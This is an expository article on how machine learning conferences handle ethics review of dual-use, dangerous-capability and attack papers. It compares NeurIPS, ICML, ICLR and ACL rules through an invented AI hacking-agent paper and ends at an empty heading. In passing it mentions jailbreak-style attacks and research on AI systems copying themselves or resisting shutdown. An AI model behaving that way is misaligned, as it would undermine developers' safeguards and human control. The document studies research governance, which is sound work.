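# Ethics Review of Dual-Use and Dangerous-Capability Papers at Machine Learning Conferences

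## How ethics review works at a machine learning conference

Ethics review at a machine learning conference is an extra round of peer review for papers that may cause harm. Ordinary reviewers judge whether the science is sound. If one of them flags an ethical problem, the conference asks volunteers with expertise in areas such as privacy, law or fairness to read the paper, comment on its risks and suggest changes. The three leading general machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), all let reviewers flag papers this way. Many flags concern bias, consent or personal data. The procedure also covers research that reveals how to attack an AI system, or that shows an AI system can help people do serious damage.

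In many sciences, researchers establish their results in journals, but machine learning researchers compete for places at a handful of annual conferences. ICML received 4,990 submissions in 2020, and NeurIPS received more than 9,400. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) puts NeurIPS's growth at roughly 40% a year over five years. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* states that publication in top venues often significantly affects a researcher's career. A conference therefore has some leverage over authors if it makes acceptance depend on how they handle a dangerous result.

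### The path of a paper

According to Communications of the ACM, a big conference has one or two program chairs, who run the review process and make the final decisions. Below them are several hundred area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a batch of papers, and about 5,000 reviewers. Authors submit their papers anonymously. Reviewers declare conflicts of interest, then use the titles and abstracts to bid for papers they feel able to judge.

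The details vary by conference and year. The main-track handbook for NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text and requires a completed paper checklist, which covers ethics, social impact and reproducibility. Technical reviewers (the ordinary peer reviewers) then describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses and score it from 1 to 6. The area chair adds a first summary, telling the authors what might change the outcome. The authors reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and then join a discussion, which later continues without them. The area chair recommends a decision, a senior area chair checks it against decisions on other papers, and the program chairs decide the hard cases.

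Authors may not submit a revised paper during the discussion, so the committee decides before seeing any changes they promise. NeurIPS also lets authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. The full text of a hazardous paper may therefore already be online when a reviewer raises an ethical concern.

### Where ethics review enters

Ethics review begins with an ethics flag, a box on the review form. Technical reviewers tick it if they see an ethical issue, using the conference's Code of Ethics as a guide. Area chairs can also flag papers, and under the 2026 handbook they are responsible for making sure "questionable papers" are flagged. Because a paper must be flagged first, ethics reviewers usually start after the technical reviews are in.

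The organizers then match each flagged paper with ethics reviewers, volunteers who assess only its ethics. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that an algorithm matched reviewers to papers by area of expertise, with a target of two per paper. The ethics reviewers joined the paper's committee much as an outside expert on a technical point might. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers asked volunteers to take up to five papers each. The main review period ran for two weeks in July, and a second, for late requests, lasted until August 13.

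Ethics reviewers write comments that describe a paper's risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The technical reviewers, the area chair and the authors can all read these comments, and the authors can respond. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) points out that the authors have already seen their technical scores by then. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, as that decision stays with the program committee.

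For most papers, the ethics reviewers' advice is not binding. The committee accepts or rejects the paper in the usual way, and if it is accepted, the authors revise it as they see fit. To ensure a change, the committee can use conditional acceptance, which means the paper is accepted only once the authors have made specified changes, such as discussing risks more fully or removing a dataset. In 2020 the area chair checked the final version, known as the camera-ready. In 2021 the program chairs and ethics review chairs set the conditions after consulting the ethics reviewers. Liu and colleagues note that in 2021 conditional acceptance was the only case in which anyone verified, before acceptance, that the authors had followed the ethics reviewers' recommendations.

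Program chairs can also reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality, though they describe this as a last resort. Bengio and colleagues report only one such rejection from the main track in 2021. It was due as much to timing as to the ethical problem, because the chairs judged that the authors could not realistically make the required changes before the camera-ready deadline. In its 2026 call, NeurIPS reserves rejection for gross violations of its code and says that in past cases it gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

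NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) instructed technical reviewers to keep their score independent of any ethical concern. The 2026 scoring scale, however, gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as one example of a reason for the lowest score. A technical reviewer can now lower a hazardous paper's score on ethical grounds even if no ethics reviewer has read it.

### Dual use, dangerous capabilities and attacks

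Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that searches for new medicines and screens out poisonous molecules could be changed to search for poisons. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, written for the computational linguistics conferences, apply the term to problems with either the intended or the potential uses of research. Even work on making AI more reliable can qualify. Liu and colleagues quote authors who remark that checking a neural network for flaws helps its owner repair them and also helps an adversary exploit them. Because the label fits so many papers, a conference cannot rely on it alone to decide which ones need special care.

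A dangerous-capability paper is narrower than a dual-use paper. It shows or measures an AI system's ability to help cause serious harm, for example in hacking or weapons development. Researchers might have a language model attack a practice computer network and report how often it breaks in without human help. Defenders need this information, but a criminal might also use it to choose a tool.

An attack paper's main contribution is a way to make an AI system fail, leak data or drop its safeguards, such as a method of wording requests so that a chatbot gives answers its developer trained it to refuse. Many attack papers involve no dangerous capability, such as those that make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, but an attack on a product in public use raises the immediate question of whether the product's owner knows about it. Bengio and colleagues list among the common problems of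 2021 attacks on deployed systems that were published before the party concerned had been adequately informed. The usual remedy in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the owner of a flawed system about the flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing it.

### Misconduct and human subjects

Ethics review is separate from the policing of cheating, but NeurIPS confused the two in the early years of its ethics review. The 2021 review form listed plagiarism among the ethical issues a reviewer could tick, which the chairs later acknowledged was an error. Reviewers flagged papers for plagiarism, and some flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented. In 2022 the ethics review chairs handed plagiarism and other integrity cases to the program chairs, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji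 and colleagues, 2022). Flag totals from those years therefore include papers with nothing hazardous in them.

NeurIPS has two codes. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji explain in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* that the Code of Conduct covers professional behavior, including plagiarism and fraud, while the Code of Ethics covers research practice and the effects of research on society. For misconduct such as secretly arranging favorable reviews with a reviewer, the program chairs can reject all of an author's pending papers and inform the author's employer. In the 2026 call, NeurIPS describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process", although its handbook also allows it to punish violations of the Code of Ethics, up to revoking a paper's publication.

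Another related process is review by a university ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, which protects human research subjects. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared these boards with the impact requirement that NeurIPS introduced in 2020. A board reviews research on human subjects before it begins and looks mainly at direct effects on those subjects, whereas NeurIPS asked nearly all authors about the later consequences of their research for society once the work was complete. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) makes a similar distinction between harm from carrying out a study and harm from publishing it, and expects authors to consider both.

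An institutional review board may have no reason to examine a hazardous study that has no human participants, such as one in which a language model attacks a simulated network. Conference reviewers may therefore be the first outsiders to ask about its risks. By then, the researchers have already built the attack or measured the capability, but they can still decide how to describe it, what code or data to release, and whom to warn.

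NeurIPS requires authors to follow their institution's procedures for studies with human participants. Where no formal procedure exists, it accepts an informal equivalent, such as review by colleagues. Luccioni and colleagues explain that the conference did not require ethics board approval in 2022 because access to such boards varies greatly between countries.

### From the 2018 proposal to the 2026 process

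Some computing conferences reviewed ethics before machine learning conferences did. Prunkl and colleagues describe networking conferences that required board approval for research on users or their data and reserved the right to make their own assessment. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, published a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After long debate, the committee printed a statement at the top of the article noting the controversy. The concern in these cases was harm done during the research. The idea that reviewers should also consider how a finished technology might affect society became more widely discussed in 2018, with a proposal from members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery.

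*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a blog post, proposed a disclosure rule under which peer reviewers would require every paper to consider its reasonable negative impacts along with its positive ones. The group said that conferences should still publish a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good, and that the research community should hold researchers to account for their choice of projects by other means.

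NeurIPS adopted the disclosure idea in 2020 and added a pilot ethics review. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a statement of broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences. A flagged paper went to ethics reviewers only if the area chair shared the concern and the paper had strong technical reviews.

Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds during the 2020 pilot. Liu and colleagues write that this became possible only in 2021. But in the 2020 call for papers, the chairs reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and named research with a primary purpose of harm or injury as an example. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that reprints the chairs' report, records that four papers were rejected because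 of ethical considerations. Prunkl and colleagues cite the same number of rejections among papers sent to the ethics reviewers.

The mistake probably comes from a narrower rule. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) promised that no submission would be rejected solely because of its broader impact section, but the chairs could still reject the research itself. The role of the ethics reviewers was also unclear at the time. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quoted the computer scientist Michael Littman as saying that acceptance of a flagged paper depended on a positive assessment from them, which comes close to a veto. According to the chairs' report, however, the technical reviewers, area chairs and program chairs all took part in the decision.

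In 2021 the organizers replaced the compulsory stand-alone statement with the paper checklist. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, though the discussion counted toward the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine. Answering "no" to a checklist question was not by itself a ground for rejection. The organizers also released the first public criteria for ethics review that year. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) presented these in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* as a response to requests for more structure and transparency. The organizers opened ethics review to all flagged papers, regardless of their technical scores, because they reasoned that every author could learn from the comments. Beygelzimer and colleagues stated that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers, but that program chairs could do so in extreme cases.

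The 2022 NeurIPS chairs aimed for consistency and released a first draft of a provisional code of ethics. During that year's reviews, participants were still asking whether ethical problems alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. The Code of Ethics took effect the following year, when the *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) introduced it as a minimal standard for all papers.

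The process changed little between 2021 and 2026. The program committee flags papers, ethics reviewers comment on them, and the chairs make the decisions. NeurIPS does not publicly label a submission as flagged while ethics review is under way, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects authors from being shamed over a concern that may prove groundless, but outsiders must rely on what the chairs and authors decide to release.

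## What the written rules ask of a hazardous paper

Conferences publish their ethics review rules but keep most outcomes private. The rules that matter most for hazardous research in 2026 come from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system of the computational linguistics conferences. This section compares these rules using an invented paper.

Suppose researchers build an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task step by step. They set it to attack copies of popular web software on a closed network. The agent breaks into many of the copies through publicly known flaws that the maintainers have already fixed. In two of the programs, it also finds flaws that the maintainers do not know about. The researchers write up the results and attach the agent's code so that others can repeat the experiment. This is a dangerous-capability paper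 rather than an attack paper, because the AI system does the attacking and the target is ordinary software.

### NeurIPS

NeurIPS has the most detailed rules of the four. Under its Code of Ethics, it does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" and prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". The weapons ban is narrow. Few authors would describe their primary goal that way, and research with another goal can still make weapons deadlier.

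Read literally, the ban on facilitating illegal activity would cover the invented paper, which shows how to automate breaking into other people's computers, a crime in most countries. NeurIPS is very unlikely to intend this, because its code includes guidance for authors who expose security flaws. But it gives reviewers no test for distinguishing a paper that facilitates a crime from one that warns of it.

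Most of the other clauses require authors to think and write about harm. On safety, authors should consider foreseeable situations in which someone could use or misuse their technology to harm, injure or kill people. On security, they should consider whether applications of their work could open vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents and, if so, take "concrete steps" to recommend or build protections. A clause on deception covers theft, fraud, harassment and the impersonation of public figures. The code has no clause on biological weapons or on AI systems that escape human control, though its reading list includes an article on the dual use of drug-discovery software.

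Two more clauses concern release. Authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control its use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure, also called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

The disclosure clause plainly applies to the two unknown software flaws in the invented paper, and the researchers should report them to the maintainers. It fits the main finding less well. Nobody owns the general ability of AI agents to exploit software, so there is no obvious party to warn and no single fix to wait for. The clause on safeguards also fits poorly because it is about models, and the researchers have no model of their own to release, only code that uses another company's model to carry out attacks.

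#### The demand for reproducible work

In the same part of the code, NeurIPS also asks that every submission include enough information for others to reproduce the results. When authors release research artifacts, they should make the source code, model weights and settings accessible for outsiders to examine. NeurIPS lists both as ways to reduce harm, and for most papers they are, since an outsider who can rerun a system can find its faults. For the invented paper, though, full instructions for reproducing the result are also full instructions for breaking into software, and the code does not specify whether openness or controlled release takes priority.

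In its paper checklist guidelines on releasing code and data, NeurIPS promises not to reject a paper simply for leaving out code, unless the code is central to the contribution. It gives proprietary code as an example of a good reason. The guidelines don't mention danger as a reason, but their wording doesn't exclude it. Authors must still provide some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the work, though they can limit access, for instance to registered users. The invented paper could therefore describe its agent in outline, with the code available only to vetted researchers.

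The 2026 scoring scale in the NeurIPS handbook lists both inadequate reproducibility and incompletely addressed ethical considerations among the reasons to reject a paper. An author who withholds code to address an ethical concern may therefore lose points for reproducibility.

#### The invented paper at NeurIPS

NeurIPS rejects papers before review if they lack a checklist. Besides answering the question on code, authors must state whether their work conforms to the Code of Ethics, whether they have discussed its negative effects on society, and whether they have safeguards for releasing high-risk models. NeurIPS expects them to point out a harmful application if they see a "direct path" to it. Someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone who develops a general method for training neural networks need not. The invented paper has about as direct a path as possible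 to criminal hacking, so its authors should discuss that use.

They could also discuss remedies, and the guidelines suggest gated release, monitoring for misuse and "providing defenses in addition to attacks". NeurIPS was firmer about defenses in its 2023 ethics guidelines for reviewers. These gave the example of a new adversarial attack, a method of fooling an AI system with specially designed inputs, for which defenses and other mitigation "would be expected, as is standard in computer security". Their advice ends with the principle that ethics should "guide, not limit" discovery.

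The NeurIPS review form has one field for ethical concerns and no categories, so a technical reviewer can flag the paper without classifying the hazard. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* lists "safety and security" as one of eight risk areas, with autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples. NeurIPS asked ethics reviewers to "validate or disprove" the flag and to judge whether the authors had done enough about the risk, though a paper need not resolve it completely. For the invented paper, an ethics reviewer might ask for confirmation that the maintainers know about the two flaws and advise the authors to keep the agent's code private.

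The program committee can ignore that advice. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process", so the committee could accept a paper with its code attached even after reading a recommendation to withhold the code. Ethics is still part of the decision, because NeurIPS expects technical reviewers to consider the Code of Ethics as well as technical merit.

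NeurIPS has been less consistent about who can reject a paper on ethical grounds. In 2023 it reserved these decisions for the area chairs. The 2026 handbook lets the program chairs reject papers in extreme cases, while the call for ethics reviewers refers to the program committee as a whole.

#### If the paper is a benchmark

The researchers could also turn their test network into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, and submit it to the separate Evaluations and Datasets track, where the threshold for a flag is higher. NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers in this track to flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the Code of Ethics and they do not feel confident enough to assess the issue or suggest a remedy themselves. One of its examples is a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that seems to lack proper access controls, where the reviewer does not know the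 field's best practices well enough to help. A reviewer who feels confident about computer security would handle the invented benchmark without flagging it. This saves the ethics reviewers' time, but it depends on technical reviewers knowing the limits of their expertise.

The track is also stricter about code. If the main contribution is a tool that others can run, such as a benchmarking platform, the authors must release the code when they submit. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reject such a paper if the code is missing without a convincing justification. It allows restricted access to datasets in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, through an established system for checking who is asking. Researchers who measure dangerous capabilities often publish their work as benchmarks, so they face the strongest pressure to release everything.

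### ICML

ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code and refers readers to that code for a fuller discussion. It places a lighter duty on authors. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, applications or data, and must discuss those risks and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce the risks where feasible.

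Authors need not, however, deal comprehensively with risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This exception is sensible because almost any advance in machine learning could help a criminal somehow, and a paragraph saying so in every paper would tell readers nothing. The exception would not apply to the invented paper, because hacking is its result and cannot be called speculative.

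A paper that makes AI agents better at long programming tasks in general is the difficult case. Its authors may never mention security, but the improved agent may also be better at hacking. Whether they must discuss this depends on whether a reviewer considers it foreseeable, and ICML does not define "foreseeable". The exception could therefore cover some of the papers that most increase dangerous capabilities.

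A reviewer who flags a paper at ICML must indicate on the review form what expertise the ethics reviewer should have (ICML, 2026). The form lists six categories plus "Other". The reviewer can tick more than one and must explain the concern in detail.

| Category on the form | ICML's examples | Fit with the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Hiring algorithms | None |
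| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Human rights concerns, including weapons | Closest fit |
| Responsible research practice | Ethics board approval, participant consent | Only if the researchers ran the experiment carelessly |
| Privacy and security | Personally identifiable information | In name only |
| Legal compliance | EU AI Act, copyright, terms of use | Possible, if the experiment broke the language model's terms of use |
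| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud, collusion | None |
| Other | None | Always available |

None of the categories is for cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI systems that act outside human control. ICML's examples for "Privacy and security" all involve personal data, though the name could also cover hacking. Under legal compliance, ICML reproduces the European Union's list of banned AI practices, which includes social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces but nothing about hacking or weapons research.

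The invented paper fits best under "Inappropriate potential applications and impact", because ICML puts weapons there. ICML says authors who submit weapons papers should discuss the risks thoughtfully and "may also suggest" ways to reduce them. A paper on designing dangerous biological agents would fit in the same category. A paper showing that an AI system can copy itself to other computers, or resist being shut down, would probably have to go under "Other".

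The organizers use the answer to find an ethics reviewer. If a technical reviewer ticks "Privacy and security" for the hacking paper, it may go to an expert on personal data, and if they tick the box that mentions human rights, it may go to a human rights specialist. Neither would necessarily know whether the attached code gives a criminal anything new. The written explanation can correct the mistake if someone reads it before assigning the paper.

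*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions. If each took five papers, the maximum that NeurIPS asks of its volunteers, they could read 280, or about 1.1% of the total.

The invented paper would discuss the hacking risk in its impact statement. Technical reviewers could flag the paper and lower its score, since ICML lists unaddressed ethical considerations as a possible reason for its worst rating. The research ethics policy itself does not set a penalty for hazardous work, specify when a concern should lead to rejection, or require authors to report a vulnerability. That reporting duty appears only in the NeurIPS code, which ICML refers to for discussion of its categories without stating that the code binds ICML authors.

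### ACL Rolling Review

As a study of language models, the invented paper could go to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles papers for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors must fill in the *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which is largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. One question is whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. The guidance mentions adversarial attacks, model theft and dual use, and suggests gated release and defenses as remedies. As at NeurIPS, a justified "no" is not a ground for rejection, but authors who systematically leave relevant questions unanswered have their papers rejected without review.

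Technical reviewers and action editors (roughly equivalent to area chairs) can flag a paper, but they must justify the flag in writing. Ethics chairs then initially assess the flagged papers and pass on only those that need a full ethics review. According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, each of those papers gets one ethics reviewer.

In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, ethics chairs Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) warn that people flag too many papers, which burdens the process and might hold back valuable research. They report that a "huge majority" of flagged papers came with no real justification, often just "N/A" or "None" in the field. Many others were flagged for lacking an ethics section, which ACL Rolling Review does not require. They also advise against flagging simple copyright or consent problems, which a technical reviewer can raise directly with the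 authors.

Alikhani and Prabhakaran call it a misconception that every dataset on a sensitive topic needs ethics review. A dataset for detecting misinformation might "raise eyebrows" because of its potential dual use, they write, but this does not automatically justify a full review. They say a review may be justified if the work involves specific marginalized communities or if the annotators had to read potentially traumatizing material. Both circumstances concern harm to people who take part in the research or whose communities it studies, rather than what others might later do with the data.

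They take the same approach to high-stakes subjects such as education, medicine and law, treating a full review as unnecessary if the authors have followed regulations, taken precautions and described them in the paper. A reviewer who follows this advice has good reason not to flag the invented paper if its authors worked on a closed network and explained how they contained the agent. The advice makes sense for a system overloaded with needless flags, though it could also discourage a reviewer with a real but uncertain worry about misuse.

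The standard for ethics reviewers raises a similar difficulty. ACL Rolling Review defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field, and notes that norms evolve. The level of risk considered normal can therefore rise. Once many researchers have published agents that exploit software, another such agent may fall within the norms, even if it works much better than its predecessors.

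If an ethics reviewer does take on the invented paper, any objection has to rest on the ACL's own code of ethics, most obviously its principles on avoiding harm and analyzing possible risks. Another principle allows access to computing resources only with authorization or when the public good compels it, but researchers who attacked their own copies have not broken it. The reviewer should also propose a remedy. One of ACL Rolling Review's example reviews concerns a system that could expose people's sexual orientation. The reviewer in that example sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. An ethics reviewer could request the same promise for the hacking agent. None of the other three venues gives its reviewers such a clear precedent for withholding everything.

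The ethics chairs might not let the case get that far. The ACL recommendations limit them to ethical issues "in the execution of the research". The researchers in the invented case executed their study carefully, and the danger comes from publishing it. Yet the same document lists dual use among the problems an ethics reviewer may raise. The document combines several earlier texts, which may explain the conflict. Technical reviewers and area chairs have more freedom, since ACL states that the existence of ethics committees should not discourage them from rejecting a paper over ethical concerns. Conditional acceptance is also possible.

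### ICLR

ICLR's code is the oldest and most general of the four. Its organizers intended to review it every year at first, but the last review it lists was in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. ICLR presents the code as principles rather than prescriptive rules. It has no clause on weapons, dual use or the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

Some of the general principles still apply to the invented paper. Where harm is "an intentional part of the system", those responsible must ensure the harm is ethically justified. An agent built to break into software meets that description, so its authors would have to argue that the knowledge is worth the risk. Under ICLR's code, researchers should also fully disclose a system's capabilities and problems "to the appropriate parties", including anyone who may deploy it. The maintainers of the two flawed programs are arguably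 appropriate parties. But the code does not require authors to tell them before publication or allow time for a fix, and it calls for transparent and reproducible methods without an exception for dangerous ones.

The author guide for ICLR 2027, whose submission deadline was in September 2026, is more specific. All authors must read and acknowledge the code. If they think their paper raises questions under it, ICLR encourages them to add an ethics statement of up to one page, which does not count toward the page limit. Suitable topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications". That phrase describes a dangerous-capability paper better than any of ICML's categories, because it covers findings that can be harmful even if nobody builds a product from them. The statement is optional, however, so the invented paper could omit it without breaking a rule.

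ICLR encourages reviewers to raise potential violations of the code. It is less certain who would handle the concern. In 2023, ICLR sent concerns about models to the program chairs if there was no deployment and no immediate harm, and otherwise to an ethics committee. ICLR says it can refuse "at any point" to present work that violates the code.

Refusing to present a paper does not keep it from the public. For its 2027 conference, ICLR scheduled the release of reviews for October 29, 2026, six weeks after the paper deadline, and opened a public discussion in which any logged-in user could comment. After the decisions, ICLR releases every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names. If authors withdraw a paper after the deadline, ICLR keeps it on the website in a section for withdrawn papers.

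Under the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers must keep submitted code confidential, and a rejected paper becomes public only if its authors choose. If the program chairs reject the invented paper, the agent's code can stay with the people who reviewed it. At ICLR, by contrast, code that authors upload with their paper or link to in its text becomes public along with the paper and its reviews.

Authors at ICLR can avoid this if they plan ahead. Once the discussion opens, ICLR lets them post a link to their code in a comment visible only to reviewers and area chairs. They would also need to report the two unknown flaws early enough for the maintainers to fix them before the paper appears. If they don't think about these risks until a reviewer raises them, they have until the discussion period ends two weeks later to revise the paper, and by then anyone may have downloaded the original.

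## The arguments for and against using peer review to limit hazardous research

Supporters of ethics review believe that conferences can use their power over publication to make researchers consider the harm their work might do. This argument goes back to a 2018 proposal from members of the Future of Computing Academy. Critics answer that secrecy makes technology less safe, and that a conference can rarely keep a paper from the public.

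### Peer review as a lever

Hecht and colleagues argue that computing researchers routinely promise benefits to society in their papers, grant applications and press releases, yet the news is full of lost privacy, faked video and threatened jobs. They compare these researchers to doctors who write about the benefits of a treatment and ignore its side effects. Peer reviewers can correct this habit because authors need their approval to publish. The group encouraged reviewers to start with the next paper they received, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

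Under the proposal, authors must support any claim of possible harm with references to earlier research or reputable news reports, as they would a technical claim. If the harm seems to outweigh the benefit, they should describe other technologies or policies that could change that. The proposal restricts one-sided accounts of hazardous research more than the research itself. The group would still publish a harmful paper that describes its effects honestly, but would have reviewers reject one that misrepresents them, such as a study that predicts illness from people's online behavior and praises early diagnosis without discussing the tracking of personal data.

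Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions when they promise benefits, and that many harms are easy to foresee. They also expected some authors to write boilerplate, which they considered better than silence. As a starting rule, they suggested discussing any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

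That rule works for familiar harms such as deepfakes, but it works poorly for dangerous-capability papers, because the most valuable of them report something no newspaper has covered yet. Detail can also be harmful, since a thorough account of how a criminal could use an attack might help the criminal, a risk that doesn't arise when a paper discusses job losses. None of the group's examples is an attack paper, and the proposal does not address this difficulty.

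The general argument still became influential. In its 2023 ethics guidelines, NeurIPS repeated the group's claim that researchers can no longer "simply assume" that their work has a net positive impact.

### What impact statements might achieve

After NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory in 2020, Prunkl and colleagues listed four possible benefits:

- **Anticipation.** Researchers understand the limits of their own methods and may spot a risk long before lawmakers do.
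- **Action.** An early warning gives other researchers time to build protections and governments time to make rules.
- **Reflection.** Researchers who get used to thinking about consequences may choose different projects.
- **Coordination.** A large collection of statements shows where the field agrees and disagrees about risks.

Early warning is probably the most useful of these for an attack paper, because the inventors of an attack understand it before anyone else and can often suggest a defense.

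Prunkl and colleagues also listed six risks of requiring these statements. Statements may be vague, biased or speculative. A short statement may trivialize ethics by making consequences look easy to predict. Researchers may come to resent ethics as paperwork, and the community may split along political or institutional lines. The requirement may wrongly suggest, for instance, that individual authors are the best judges of their own work or that ethics is something to add at the end. A statement that omits or plays down a serious risk may also give readers a false sense of security. This last risk seems the most serious for hazardous papers, because a reader who sees a paragraph on misuse may assume that someone competent has checked it.

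Authors have reasons to write weak statements. They work to tight deadlines, and their employers may prefer them to discuss minor risks that don't threaten the business. They may also lack the knowledge to identify larger risks. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscientists had to list the risks of their projects when applying for grants. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went beyond minor matters had brought in specialists from other fields, which supports using outside ethics reviewers.

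Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, set out both sides of a dispute that had at times turned into name-calling. Supporters of impact statements see them as moral education that trains scientists to reflect on their work and admit its limits. Opponents think scientists should establish facts and let others decide what to do with them. They argue that society should control the uses of a technology rather than research on it, since the same car can take a patient to the hospital or run someone over. They also fear that strict review would discourage open discussion and create "black market" research out of ethicists' sight. With hazardous work, such secrecy could be worse than publication, because a laboratory that hides a dangerous result to avoid criticism also fails to warn anyone about it.

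Greene and colleagues also worry that an ethics reviewer may blame a paper for a fault that it exposes. They give the example of reviewers rejecting a method for explaining how AI models behave because the model it explains turns out to be unfair. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a chatbot's harmful answers in an attack paper may object to the paper, even though its authors only discovered the weakness.

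Greene and colleagues also warn that early restrictions can prevent good ideas from being developed. In 2004 a programmer released the code of a chess program called Fruit, which was much weaker than the best human players. Other developers improved on its ideas until their programs were almost unbeatable. This is a good argument for openness in chess, but similar improvements to a program that breaks into computers would be a reason for caution.

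### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) offers a framework reviewers can use to judge whether a particular paper will be more useful to attackers or to defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they already have the knowledge or would soon discover it themselves, and on whether they have the skill and resources to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether it leads more people to look for a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and whether that fix can reach everyone at risk.

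Researchers often defend publication on the grounds that the information is already public. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a 2026 survey of attacks on AI models, argues that a clear overview of published attacks helps defenders more than adversaries, who could read the several dozen papers anyway. This is reasonable for attacks that are already public, but it does not justify publishing a new one. Researchers also sometimes argue that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a basis for a research community's policy, because that other person is usually a member of the same community and the policy would cover them too.

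Criminals' lack of skill may protect the public less as AI improves, because language models could adapt difficult papers for them. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to turn 51 computational linguistics papers into proposals for misuse. The study did not carry out any of the proposals, so it does not show whether they would work.

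Suppose 10 criminal groups have independently discovered a flaw in a type of chatbot used by businesses. Each group attacks 100 businesses a year and succeeds whenever the business is unprotected, so without a fix there are 1,000 successful attacks a year. A paper about the flaw would reach another 100 groups, 20 of which have the skill to use it. Whether publication increases or reduces the number of successful attacks then depends on how many businesses the fix protects.

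| Invented case | Groups able to attack | Businesses protected | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paper, no fix | 10 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Paper, and the fix reaches most businesses | 30 | 80% | 600 |
| Paper, and the fix reaches half of them | 30 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Paper, but no fix exists | 30 | 0% | 3,000 |
| Private report to the maker, no paper | 10 | 80% | 200 |

With a fix that reaches 80% of businesses, publication prevents 400 attacks a year. If no fix exists, the same paper causes 2,000 more.

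Suppose *A* groups have the method anyway, publication gives it to *N* more, and the fix protects a share *f* of businesses. Publication then reduces the number of attacks if (*A* + *N*)(1 − *f*) < *A*, or equivalently if *f* > *N*/(*A* + *N*). The break-even point here is 20/30, so the fix must protect more than two-thirds of businesses.

The last row of the table shows the best case for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker privately and the fix still reaches 80% of businesses. Only 200 attacks then succeed. Publication with the 80% fix is better than a private report only if the report alone would protect fewer than 40% of businesses, perhaps because the maker ignores it. The example leaves out what the designers of other systems learn from the paper, which is a large part of the case for openness.

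### The case for openness

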